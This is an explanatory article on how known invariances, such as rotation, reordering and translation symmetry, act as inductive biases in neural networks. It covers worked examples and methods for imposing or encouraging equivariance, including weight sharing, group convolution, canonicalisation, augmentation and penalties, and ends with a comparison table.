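# Known invariances as inductive biases, and how neural networks generalise outside their training distribution

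## What is an inductive bias, and what is a known invariance?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match the right answers on a collection of examples, the training data. These examples alone do not determine the network's output for any other input. That output also depends on the network's inductive bias, which is whatever makes training produce one function rather than another that fits the training data equally well. A bias can come from the design of the network or from the training procedure. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2024) gives the convolutional network as an example of a bias that comes from design. When an image shifts sideways, the network's internal responses shift with it, whatever its weights.

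Some biases rest on knowledge people have before collecting any data. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when turned on its side, and a molecule has the same energy whichever way it points. A known invariance is a change that people know in advance will either leave the right answer unchanged or alter it in a predictable way.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show by counting that training data alone rule out no output at an unseen input, and make no output there more common than another among the functions that fit the data. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the right output for m of the inputs. Exactly k^(n−m) functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input and any output, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions, or one in k,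 give that output at that input.

Their worked example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as both inputs and outputs. The learner observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible value of f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x and answer 0, but the function x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taking the remainder after division by 19, also fits the three points and gives 9. Restricting the candidates to a small family does not resolve this, because the straight lines and the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x² each form a family of 361 functions, and each family contains a perfect fit. The three data points give no reason to prefer the lines. Success on earlier problems cannot ultimately justify that preference either, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem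 and the same counting argument applies to it.

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. Tom Mitchell had already made the need for a bias central to machine learning in 1980. Gordon and desJardins cite his definition, under which a bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another, apart from the requirement to fit the examples.

The No Free Lunch theorems give equal weight to every conceivable function, and nearly all of these are tables of arbitrary values, so the theorems do not prove that learning is hopeless. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share much of their structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit it well. This is compatible with the formula in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), under which a learner's performance depends on the overlap between the functions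 it favours and the functions that occur. A bias is therefore good or bad only relative to a problem. A known invariance is appealing because one can often justify it for the problem at hand, which is harder to do for a general preference for "simple" functions.

More data of the same kind does not remove the difficulty. *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (Mouli and Ribeiro, 2021) describes a hypothetical training set with infinitely many examples in which the sequence (A, B) has the label C, and none with the sequence (B, A). The probability of label C given (B, A) is undefined, because (B, A) has probability zero under the training distribution. If the designer knows that order does not affect the label, they can conclude that (B, A) also has the label C.

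### Groups, orbits, invariance and equivariance

To describe such knowledge mathematically, we start with a group, a set of transformations that can be composed and undone. The rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four. Two quarter turns make a half turn, which is also in the set, and a three-quarter turn undoes a quarter turn. All rotations in three-dimensional space form an infinite group, and all reorderings of a list form a finite one. We write gx for the result of applying a transformation g to an input x. The orbit of x is the set of all inputs that the group's transformations can produce from x. Under the group of four rotations, the orbit of a photograph is that photograph in its four orientations.

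A function f has an invariance under the group if f(gx) = f(x) for every g and every x, so that it takes a single value on each orbit. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) uses the standard example of labelling pictures as cats or dogs. We have no formula for the true labelling function, but we know that rotating a picture doesn't change its label. The right group depends on the task. Mouli and Ribeiro point out that a half turn makes a handwritten 6 into a 9, so the group of four is wrong for digits. Small tilts don't change a digit's label, but they do not form a group, because enough of them add up to a half turn.

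Molecules are a clearer example. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes that leave the energy unchanged: moving the whole structure, rotating it, reflecting it, or numbering its atoms in a different order. Nobody has to infer these invariances from data. A learned potential is a faster substitute for quantum-mechanical equations that physicists know in full but can solve only with a great deal of computation (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026, *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*).

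Unlike the energy, the forces change when the molecule rotates. Each force is an arrow attached to an atom, and if the molecule turns by 90 degrees, so does the arrow. This is equivariance, f(gx) = g f(x), in which the output transforms along with the input. Invariance is the special case in which the transformation leaves the output unchanged. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) gives the two conditions as E(QR) = E(R) for the energy and F(QR) = Q F(R) for the forces, where R is the positions of the atoms and Q is a rotation. The second condition follows from the first because the forces are the negative gradient of the energy, the direction in which it falls fastest. Differentiating E(QR) = E(R) with respect to the positions gives Qᵀ∇E(QR) = ∇E(R), where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, and multiplying both sides by −Q gives the condition on the forces.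 A network that predicts an invariant energy and differentiates it therefore has equivariant forces. A network that outputs forces directly, as several recent ones do, is not guaranteed to be equivariant unless its designers build that in separately.

The equivariance error of a model is the measured difference between f(gx) and g f(x). A model can be more accurate than another and still have a larger equivariance error, as *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* shows in a toy demonstration with two altered potentials for a cluster of atoms. The first contained a term that depended on the cluster's orientation. Its average energy error was 0.024, but its forces did not rotate with the structure. The second contained a term built only from distances to the centre of mass. Its forces rotated correctly to the limit of numerical precision, although its energy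 error was 0.089, nearly four times larger.

An invariance of the right answer also differs from a symmetry of the data. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes an invariant distribution as one that treats all points of an orbit equally. Collections of photographs do not, since most pictures are upright even though rotating them would not change their labels. Data like these, in which some transformed versions of an input are much more common than others, are symmetry-biased. Mouli and Ribeiro regard this as an ordinary way to save effort. People collecting the data have no reason to gather sideways pictures if orientation does not affect the label, so the training set contains almost none.

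### Transformation shifts and other shifts

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. It describes which inputs occur, how often, and with which answers. A test is in-distribution if its examples come from the same distribution, and out-of-distribution if there is a distribution shift, meaning that they come from a different one. A common subdivision, set out for example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), separates covariate shift, where the inputs change, from concept shift, where the relation between input and answer changes. A vision system that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night faces a covariate shift. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when test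 inputs fall where there were no training inputs. In such a region, the training data contain no relation between input and answer to compare with the new one.

For studying invariances, it matters more whether the shift is a transformation shift, meaning that the test inputs are transformed versions of inputs like those in training. *LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) formally defines a test example under this shift as (gx, gy), where (x, y) is an input and its answer drawn from the training distribution, and g is a transformation applied to both. If the answer is invariant, gy equals y.

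Such a shift can greatly reduce the accuracy of a network that lacks the invariance. Mourdoukoutas, Federici and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Invariant Deep Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary convolutional network on upright handwritten digits. It correctly classified 99.0% of upright test digits but only 47.2% of rotated ones. Confusion between 6 and 9 can't explain most of the drop, because those two digits make up only about a fifth of the set.

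A known invariance does not cover shifts that its transformations cannot produce. Rotation, for example, cannot turn a daytime street into the same street at night, or a small organic molecule into a metal alloy. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to recognise cows from pictures taken mostly in green pastures, then fails to recognise a cow on a sandy beach. This shift is also outside what rotation covers, because rotating a picture of a pasture does not change the background to a beach.

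Under a transformation shift, every test input shares an orbit with an input that could have appeared in training, and the invariance implies that both have the same answer. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) turns this into a formal guarantee for one class of models. Under other shifts, the test inputs usually lie on orbits that contain no training data. The invariance then implies that inputs on the same orbit share an answer, but not what that answer is, so any benefit has to be less direct. Real shifts can combine the two kinds, as when a camera is both tilted and in the dark.

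Arjovsky and colleagues propose invariant risk minimisation for cases like the cow. The method searches data from several training environments, such as pictures from different countries, for correlations that hold in all of them. It relies on the misleading correlations varying between environments. A known invariance comes from outside the data, so it doesn't have to be searched for, and a single training environment is enough.

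### An example with two features

Suppose the true answer is y = x1 + x2. Swapping x1 and x2 leaves y unchanged, so y is invariant under a group with two members, the swap and the transformation that does nothing. Suppose also that every training input has x2 = 0. A linear model predicts w1x1 + w2x2.

On the training data the second term is always zero, so any model with w1 = 1 fits perfectly, whatever the value of w2. The usual choice among these infinitely many models is the one with the smallest weights, w = (1, 0). If both weights start at zero, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, finds this model even without an explicit preference for small weights. Each step changes the weights in proportion to the training inputs, whose second coordinate is zero, so w2 stays at zero. Lafon and Thomas prove more generally that gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest-weight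 fit for linear models with fewer examples than weights and linearly independent inputs. For the input (0, 1), the model with w = (1, 0) predicts 0, but the correct output is 1.

If we now require the linear model to be invariant under the swap, then w1 = w2, and the only remaining fit is w = (1, 1), which is correct everywhere. The data and the training error are unchanged.

The invariance accounts for only part of that success. The orbit of a training input (t, 0) contains just one other point, (0, t), so the swap fixes the answer only on the two axes. This is enough for a transformation shift such as (0, 1), but not for an input such as (1, 1). The function x1 + x2 + 5x1x2 is also unchanged by the swap and fits every training example, but at (1, 1) it gives 7 instead of 2. A second bias, the choice of a linear model, excludes this function. The correct answer at (1, 1) therefore depends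 on combining the invariance with the assumption of linearity, which happens to be true here. The training data also can't be used to check the invariance. If the true function had been y = x1 + 3x2, the training set would have been identical, and requiring w1 = w2 would have produced a wrong model with zero training error.

Nonlinear networks behave in much the same way. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied functions of variables that take only the values +1 and −1. Some combinations of values were missing from the training data but present in the test, which makes it a strict out-of-distribution test. They proved for several simplified kinds of network, and found in experiments with Transformers (the design behind current language models), that training tends towards the lowest-degree fit, roughly the one that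 multiplies the fewest variables together. Very large learning rates and some other architectures weaken this tendency. For example, if x1 equals 1 throughout training and the true function is x1x2 + x1x3x4, the lowest-degree fit is x2 + x3x4, which leaves out x1 just as the smallest-weight fit above leaves out x2.

One of their examples is a majority vote among three voters, with training data that never include voters 1 and 2 both voting −1. The lowest-degree fit is (x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3)/2. It is correct on all the training data, but for the votes (−1, −1, +1) it gives +1, although the majority voted −1. A majority does not depend on who cast which vote, so (−1, −1, +1) is in the same orbit as (+1, −1, −1), which the training data include with the answer −1. A model that is invariant under reordering the voters therefore gets this case right. Invariance does not help with the other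 missing case, (−1, −1, −1), because no reordering changes it and its orbit contains nothing else. That case can be settled by an equivariance, since reversing all three votes reverses the outcome and the training data include (+1, +1, +1).

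## How is an invariance imposed on a network, and how is it only encouraged?

In the two-feature example, requiring w1 = w2 made the linear model invariant under the swap, whatever value training gave the shared weight. This is a hard constraint, a design that makes the network exactly invariant whatever its weights. A soft constraint favours the invariance, through training or design, but allows the network to depart from it. An unconstrained model is a network without the invariance in question built in, though it may have other invariances.

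Most networks alternate between linear layers and nonlinearities. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and a nonlinearity applies a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If every layer is equivariant, so is the whole network, because the transformation passes through one layer at a time: f2(f1(gx)) = f2(g f1(x)) = g f2(f1(x)). A designer can therefore make each layer equivariant separately.

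### Sharing weights

A linear layer maps an image of two by two pixels, numbered 1 to 4 clockwise, to another image of the same size. Its 16 weights form a matrix W, where W[i, j] is the weight from input pixel j to output pixel i. A clockwise quarter turn g moves each pixel's value to the next pixel, and pixel 4's value to pixel 1. Equivariance requires Wgx = gWx for every image x, which means Wg = gW.

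If we apply the layer and then turn the result, output pixel i + 1 receives the sum of W[i, j]x_j over all j, where index 4 is followed by index 1. If we turn the image first, the same pixel receives the sum of W[i+1, j+1]x_j. These sums agree for every image only if W[i+1, j+1] = W[i, j]. Applying this rule four times returns to the starting entry, so the 16 weights form four sets of four equal weights. The rows of W are (a, b, c, d), (d, a, b, c), (c, d, a, b) and (b, c, d, a). Here a is the weight from a pixel to itself, c is the weight from the opposite corner, and b and d are the weights from the two neighbours. Training can set these four numbers to any values. Half turns and three-quarter turns need no separate check, since a matrix that commutes with g also commutes with g applied two or three times.

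*On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (Navarro and Wilkinson, 2026) uses the general form of this rule to build networks for images of liquid crystals. If a transformation sends input position j to σ(j) and output position i to π(i), then W[π(i), σ(j)] = W[i, j], so all index pairs in the same orbit share one free weight. For quarter turns of a three-by-three image, this reduces the number of free weights from 81 to 21.

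If the output has to be a single invariant number, one linear layer must give all four pixels the same weight. It can therefore compute only their sum, and it cannot distinguish two bright pixels side by side, (1, 1, 0, 0), from two on a diagonal, (1, 0, 1, 0). An equivariant layer followed by ReLU and a sum can distinguish them. With a = b = 1 and c = d = 0, subtracting 1 from every output, applying ReLU and adding up the results gives 1 for the side-by-side image and 0 for the diagonal image, in every orientation. Designers therefore usually keep the intermediate layers equivariant and make only the last step invariant. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, explain that invariant features no longer show whether the parts of an object are in the right arrangement.

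ReLU is safe here because it treats values the same way at every position, and a quarter turn only moves values. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, must be equal across each orbit. Normalisation, which rescales a layer's values during training, must also be the same across each orbit. Navarro and Wilkinson replace the standard method, which computes separate statistics for each position, with one that pools them over an orbit.

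For other groups the equal weights are harder to find by inspection, but the condition Wg = gW is always a set of linear equations in the entries of W. Finzi, Welling and Wilson (2021), in *A Practical Method for Constructing Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons for Arbitrary Matrix Groups*, solve these equations by computer. They need one matrix equation for each generator, where the generators are a small set of transformations that combine to produce the whole group. The turns of a square can be built from one generator, all reorderings of a list from two, and the roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ members of the Rubik's cube group from six. For continuous rotations in three dimensions, the generators are infinitesimal rotations about the three axes. The solutions form a subspace, so any allowed weight matrix is a linear combination of fixed basis matrices, and training adjusts only the coefficients.

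Several familiar designs are special cases. For shifts of a list that wraps round at the end, the solution has one free weight per displacement, which makes it a convolution. For all reorderings of a list, the solution has only two free weights, whatever the list's length: one connects each entry to itself, and every pair of entries shares the other. The small filters of ordinary convolutional networks, often three by three pixels, come from an additional preference for nearby pixels, which shift equivariance does not imply.

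Most of the extra computation happens before training. Solving the constraints on W directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of entries in W. Finzi and colleagues consider this too slow beyond about 5,000 entries, so they also give a faster iterative method. The finished network runs about as fast as an ordinary fully connected network, but fully connected layers are slow at the sizes common for images.

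### Group convolution

An ordinary convolution slides one filter over the image and records how well the filter matches the image at each position. If I(p) is the image at pixel p and ψ is the filter, the output at position t is the sum over p of I(p)ψ(p − t). Rotating the image does not simply rotate this output, because a quarter turn makes vertical edges horizontal, and a filter that responds to vertical edges does not respond to horizontal ones.

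Cohen and Welling also rotate the filter. Their first layer computes, for every combination g of a shift and a quarter turn,

output(g) = Σ_p I(p) ψ(g⁻¹p).

The output is now a stack of four maps, one for each orientation of the filter. Later layers take such a stack F as input, so their filters ψ must extend over orientations as well as positions. The formula becomes output(g) = Σ_h F(h)ψ(g⁻¹h), where the sum is over every element h of the group.

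This is equivariant. Transforming the input by u replaces F(h) with F(u⁻¹h), and substituting h = uk turns the sum into Σ_k F(k)ψ(g⁻¹uk). Since g⁻¹u is the inverse of u⁻¹g, the new output at g equals the original output at u⁻¹g, so the output is also transformed by u. A quarter turn of the image rotates each of the four maps in the stack and moves it one place along. Taking the maximum over the four orientations, and then over all positions, gives an invariant result.

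This construction shares weights heavily but does not reduce the amount of computation. An ordinary layer with K input maps, K output maps and filters of n by n pixels has K²n² weights and does K²n² multiplications per pixel. The filter sizes in *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) imply that the group version, with K filters in each layer, has four times as many weights and does sixteen times as many multiplications. Cohen and Welling halve the number of filters, which brings the weights back to K²n² but still leaves four times as many multiplications as in the ordinary layer. They describe the overhead as negligible, which is true only in comparison with an ordinary convolution that uses the same enlarged set of filters. Adding reflections makes each stack eight maps deep instead of four.

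Equivariance is exact only under certain conditions. If a layer keeps only every second pixel to save computation, its output is equivariant to shifts by an even number of pixels but not by an odd number. *HexaConv* (2018) notes that convolution is exactly equivariant to shifts only on an infinite plane, and real images have edges. The construction also needs a finite list of orientations, and quarter turns are the only rotations that map a square grid onto itself. For finer angles, Navarro and Wilkinson reorder the pixels inside a circle to approximate a turn of 360/k degrees, with k up to 256. Their network is exactly equivariant to these reorderings, but not to the rotations they approximate.

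### Invariant inputs

A simpler option for molecules is to give the network only the distances between atoms and the angles between bonds. These do not change when a molecule moves or turns, so the output cannot change either, whatever the network's design.

A synthetic problem from Finzi and colleagues illustrates the reduction. The input is two five-dimensional vectors, ten numbers in all, and the target is sin‖x1‖ − ‖x2‖³/2 + x1·x2/(‖x1‖‖x2‖). The last term is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the target depends only on their two lengths and that angle. A network given only these three quantities would be invariant under every rotation and reflection.

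The list of quantities grows quickly with the number of atoms. A structure with 100 atoms has 4,950 distances and 485,100 angles, unless the designer keeps only those between near neighbours. The network still has to handle changes in how the atoms are numbered, because renumbering them puts the same distances in a different order.

A more serious risk is removing information that the answer depends on. The full set of distances between atoms determines a molecule's structure except for its position, orientation and handedness, so a molecule and its mirror image have the same distances. This doesn't affect energy predictions, because reflection leaves energy unchanged, but a model given only distances can't predict whether a molecule is the left-handed or right-handed form. Invariant inputs also can't produce a direction without further steps, such as differentiating the predicted energy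 to get forces, as the previous section described.

### Vectors and tensors inside the network

Another way to handle continuous rotations is to use geometric objects as the features in the hidden layers. Some features are scalars, single numbers that a rotation does not change. Others are vectors, which a rotation Q changes from v to Qv, or matrices, which it changes from A to QAQᵀ. Higher-order tensors follow the same pattern, with one more factor of Q for each additional order.

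The condition Wg = gW again determines which linear layers are possible. In the plane, let W have rows (a, b) and (c, d). Commuting with a quarter turn forces d = a and c = −b, and every matrix of this form commutes with all other rotations of the plane. In three dimensions, only multiples of the identity matrix commute with every rotation. A layer may therefore add vectors with different weights, but it must give every coordinate of a given vector the same weight.

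No linear equivariant layer can turn a scalar into a non-zero vector, because a scalar has no direction. More generally, according to Navarro and Wilkinson, if any hidden layer lacks the kind of feature that the output needs, the corresponding output is zero and no later linear layer can recover it.

Nonlinearities that act on each coordinate separately now break the symmetry, because a rotation changes the coordinates' values. For example, a half turn changes the sign of both coordinates. If v = (1, 0), applying ReLU and then turning gives (−1, 0), but turning and then applying ReLU gives (0, 0). ReLU preserved the symmetry in the pixel example because a rotation moved values without changing them.

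A nonlinearity may change a vector's length by a factor that does not depend on the vector's direction. The gated nonlinearity that Finzi and colleagues use multiplies a vector v by σ(s), where s is a scalar from the previous layer and σ is an ordinary nonlinear function. Since s does not change under a rotation Q, Qv becomes σ(s)Qv = Q(σ(s)v), as equivariance requires. Navarro and Wilkinson instead compute the factor from the vector's own length, as tanh(‖v‖)/(2‖v‖).

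Finzi and colleagues prove that linear layers and gates are still not enough. Suppose a network has to output the angle between two input vectors. Linear equivariant layers cannot make a scalar from vectors, so every scalar in the network, including its output, is a constant. Adding a layer that multiplies features together fixes this. The dot product of two vectors is a scalar, and a matrix times a vector is a vector, so such products are equivariant and let different kinds of features interact.

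These products and the size of the tensors are why such networks need so much computation. In three dimensions, a tensor with p factors of Q contains 3^p numbers. A layer of 256 numbers in the design by Finzi and colleagues holds 70 scalars, 23 vectors, 7 matrices and 2 tensors with p = 3. In *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) cite the heavy computation that tensor products require as one reason to seek methods that don't change the network's design.

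### Averaging over the group

Any function f becomes invariant if we run it on every transformed version of the input and average the results:

f_avg(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(g⁻¹x),

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. Transforming x only changes the order of the terms in the sum. If the output should be equivariant, we transform each result back before averaging, so that g f(g⁻¹x) replaces f(g⁻¹x). A function that already has the symmetry stays the same, and a continuous function stays continuous.

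The method needs no access to the inside of the network, but it needs one run for each transformation, so quarter turns take four runs and all reorderings of ten atoms take 3,628,800. For continuous rotations the sum becomes an integral, which a computer has to approximate. Elhag, Rusch and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning*, approximate such integrals with 100 random rotations when they measure how equivariant a network is. A model built with such a random sample would be only approximately invariant.

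### Canonicalisation

Canonicalisation avoids the many runs by turning each input to a standard pose before the network sees it. If h(x) is the transformation that takes the standard pose to x, the invariant model is f(h(x)⁻¹x), and the equivariant one is h(x)f(h(x)⁻¹x). For shifts of a point cloud, we can subtract the first point's position from every point. For reorderings of a list of numbers, we can sort the list. This takes one run of the network plus the work of finding the pose, for which some designs use a second, equivariant network.

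With rotations, a small change in the input can cause a large change in its standard pose. Suppose we rotate every cloud of points in the plane until its first point lies on the positive x-axis. If the first point is close to the centre, moving it from (0.001, 0) to (0, 0.001) hardly changes the cloud, but the network now receives the whole cloud turned by 90 degrees. An unconstrained network may then give a very different answer.

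Dym and colleagues prove that no continuous canonicalisation exists for rotations of n points in d dimensions when n ≥ d ≥ 2, or for reorderings of two or more points in two or more dimensions. They also prove that any discontinuous canonicalisation will make some continuous networks discontinuous. Their proofs use topology, but one of their simpler examples has an elementary proof. Suppose the group acts on the real numbers by adding whole numbers, and y(x) is a continuous choice of standard representative for x. Then y(x) − x is continuous and always a whole number, so it is constant, and y(1) = y(0) + 1. This is a contradiction, because 0 and 1 are in the same orbit and should have the same representative.

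An intermediate method, frame averaging, averages over a few poses that depend on the input. Dym and colleagues show that if all the poses count equally, no finite number of them preserves continuity for rotations in the plane, and only the full average over all n! orders preserves it for reorderings. Unequal weights solve this problem. In the plane, for example, we can align each point in turn with the x-axis and weight the result by that point's distance from the centre, so that a point near the centre, whose direction is unstable, has almost no influence. This takes n runs of the network for n points. For rotations in three dimensions, their general bound is n(n − 1) runs, or 9,900 for 100 points.

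*Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (Rahman, Lim and colleagues, 2026) notes that rotating an image pushes its corners out of the frame, and that the missing pixels can change the pose the canonicalising network predicts. A design that is exact in theory is then only approximate in practice.

### Augmentation and penalties on the output

Soft methods use a network that can break the symmetry, but make it less likely to do so. The most common method is data augmentation, which trains the network on transformed copies of the examples, with labels transformed to match. Each training step draws a random transformation g for each example (x, y) and reduces the loss ℓ(f(gx), gy), where ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label. A step takes about as much computation as it would without augmentation, and the network can have any design. But the network learns the invariance from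 the training inputs, and Navarro and Wilkinson point out that learning it perfectly on those inputs does not guarantee that it holds on new data.

Elhag and colleagues generalise this by keeping the original examples and the transformed ones as separate terms:

loss = α ℓ(f(x), y) + β ℓ(f(gx), gy).

Augmentation is the case α = 0, β = 1. A larger β encourages equivariance more strongly. β can stay fixed, or it can change during training according to the size of each term's gradient.

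Both terms in this loss compare the output with a label. One can also penalise the equivariance error directly by adding β‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖² to the ordinary loss. This penalty needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled inputs. It does not measure accuracy, since a network that always outputs zero has no equivariance error, so the ordinary loss is still needed to train the network to match the labels.

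Elhag and colleagues give two ways to measure the equivariance error of a trained network. The first averages ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖ over transformations g. The second averages f(gx) and g f(x) separately and then takes the difference. The two measures behaved similarly in their experiments, but the second can miss large violations. For rotations of a vector, f(gx) and g f(x) both average to zero for any linear map f(x) = Mx, so the second error is zero even for a map that stretches the x-axis, which is not equivariant.

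A penalty can also apply to a hidden layer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, train image networks without labels. At an intermediate layer, where the features still form a grid, they compare the features of two views of an image after undoing the rotation, reflection or scaling between them. The loss is lower when matching patches resemble each other more than they resemble patches of other images, which prevents the network from making all features the same. They must exclude cropping from this part of training because it discards pixels and cannot be undone, so crops do not form a group. The penalty increases training computation by 0.8%.

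*Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers* (2025) replaces the penalty with a constraint on the training steps. It measures the equivariance error on the current batch and projects each weight update so that, to a first approximation, the update satisfies the constraint. There is no β to choose, but the constraint applies only to the inputs in the batch, so the network can still break the symmetry on other inputs.

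### Penalties on the weights

A penalty on the weights does not depend on which inputs the training data contain. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries*, start from the subspace of exactly equivariant weight matrices described above. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, and let vec(W) be the entries of W in one long column. Then QQᵀvec(W) is the nearest equivariant matrix, and the penalty is

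(λ/2)‖vec(W) − QQᵀvec(W)‖².

For the two-by-two image, the nearest equivariant matrix has the weights in each set of four replaced by their average. If the weights from each pixel to itself are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, their average is 1.0 and they contribute 0.04λ to the penalty.

Kim and colleagues prove that the equivariance error of the whole network is at most a constant C times the sum of these distances over all layers, including similar distances for the biases. The bound covers every input up to a given size, whether or not it resembles the training data. It assumes that the nonlinearities are equivariant, that their outputs cannot change arbitrarily fast, and that the weights are limited in size. C depends on these limits and on the number of layers. The theorem does not show that C is small, and a small penalty guarantees a small error only if C is moderate. An equivariant network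 can also have a large penalty, because renumbering its hidden units leaves its outputs the same but can move its weights far from the subspace.

This method has the advantage that penalties for several groups can be added together. Kim and colleagues give the example of a golf ball in a wind that blows along the y-axis. Rotating the whole scene about that axis rotates the ball's path in exactly the same way, while the symmetry about the other two axes is only approximate. Each group has its own λ, and early in training the method lowers λ for groups with large penalties. It multiplies each λ by the ratio of the smallest penalty to that group's penalty, raised to a power between 2 and 5.

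### An equivariant path beside a free one

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, write each weight matrix as a sum W = A + B, where A is exactly equivariant and B is free. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus

‖A‖²/(2σ_a²) + ‖B‖²/(2σ_b²).

This penalty corresponds to a prior belief that the entries of A and B come from normal distributions with standard deviations σ_a and σ_b. When σ_a is much larger than σ_b, the penalty weighs much more heavily on the entries of B, so the network uses B only to fit what A cannot.

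The method favours equivariance even if the widths are equal. An equivariant component of W can be split between A and B, and the smallest possible penalty for one of size t is t²/(2(σ_a² + σ_b²)). A component that breaks the symmetry can come only from B, so its penalty is t²/(2σ_b²). With the values that Finzi and colleagues use for their small physical systems, σ_a² = 100,000 and σ_b² = 1, the penalty for breaking the symmetry is about 100,000 times as large. This flexibility requires roughly twice as many weights.

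Wang describes a simpler form with two networks side by side, f = f_equivariant + f_free, and a penalty of β times the mean of ‖f_free(x)‖². As β grows, the free network's output shrinks towards zero, and as β approaches zero, the free network becomes unrestricted. Because the penalty applies to outputs rather than weights, it makes the free network's output small on the training inputs but does not guarantee that it is small on others.

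The free path can also be temporary. *Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation* (2024) adds free linear layers to an equivariant network during training, penalises their outputs, and varies their strength with a parameter θ. After training, the method sets θ to zero, leaving only the equivariant part, so equivariance is imposed on the final network although it was only encouraged during training.

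### Relaxed weight sharing

In a group convolution, the weight that connects feature h to output g depends only on g⁻¹h. Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*, replace the single filter by a mixture of L filters, whose proportions may depend on h:

Ψ(g, h) = Σ_l w_l(h) Ψ_l(g⁻¹h), for l from 1 to L.

If each w_l is the same for all h, the layer is an ordinary group convolution. In the two-by-two example with L = 1, each column of the matrix W has its own multiplier, so one input pixel can count for more than another. With L = 4, the layer can represent any four-by-four matrix, so it is unconstrained. Wang and colleagues usually use three filters. In one version of the method they start from equal proportions, and in all versions they penalise differences between the proportions, for group convolutions by α times the sum of ‖w_l(h)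 − w_l(g)‖ over all pairs. The coefficient α sets how strongly departures from equivariance are penalised, and the data then determine how far the network departs.

### Layers with an adjustable bound

None of these soft methods lets the designer set a maximum equivariance error in advance. Rahman and colleagues try to make this possible by removing the weight patterns that are most sensitive to the transformation. For an invariant output, they split the possible weights into patterns using a singular value decomposition of the group's generator, which describes how the input changes under a very small transformation. Each pattern has a singular value that measures how strongly the transformation affects it, and the layer keeps only the patterns with values below a cut-off b.

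Suppose the input is a ring of brightness values around the centre of an image. The patterns are waves around the ring, and a wave with k peaks has singular value k. A constant pattern has k = 0 and does not change under rotation. A cut-off of 1.5 keeps the constant pattern and the waves with one peak, and removes finer ones. For shifts, the same procedure amounts to blurring the image. For equivariant layers, Rahman and colleagues apply the procedure to the matrix that measures the difference between Wg and gW.

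Their bound for an invariant layer is

|w·x − w·gx| / (‖w‖‖x‖) ≤ b√n r + ε,

where n is the number of generators, r measures how far the group extends (π for rotations of the plane), and ε is the error of a first-order approximation. For the equivariant layer in its basic form, the first term also contains the square root of the number of outputs. These bounds apply to one linear layer at a time.

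These bounds can also be too loose to be useful. In the ring example, a cut-off of 1.5 gives a bound of at least 1.5π, or about 4.7, although the left-hand side can never exceed 2. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians, the bound is 1.5 × 0.52, or about 0.8, which does limit the error. Changing the cut-off is still a reliable way to make a layer more or less equivariant, even when the bound is uninformative.

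The method adds no trainable weights and can modify a network that has already been trained. The decomposition happens once for each group, but for an equivariant layer the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of weights. For an input of 14 by 14 pixels, it took nearly 15 minutes. For rotations and some other groups, Rahman and colleagues found a different decomposition that took a quarter of a second.

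### Comparison of the methods

In the table, "exact" means that the invariance or equivariance holds whatever the weights, apart from rounding errors.

| Method | Exact? | Main cost | What must be known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sharing in linear layers | Yes | Solving for the allowed weights once, before training | The generators, and how the features in each layer transform |
| Group convolution | Yes for shifts and quarter turns, except at image edges and where layers skip pixels | Four times the multiplications for the same number of weights, with quarter turns | A finite set of rotations or reflections that fits the pixel grid |
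| Invariant inputs | Yes | Many distances and angles, and possible loss of information such as handedness | Which invariant quantities the answer depends on |
| Vector and tensor features | Yes | Large tensors and products between them | Whether each input and output is a scalar, vector or tensor |
| Averaging over the group | Yes for the full average, no for a random sample | One run per transformation | The group, and how the output transforms |
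| Canonicalisation | Yes, but with jumps for rotations and for reorderings of points | One run plus finding the pose; more runs with weighted poses | A rule or a network that finds the standard pose |
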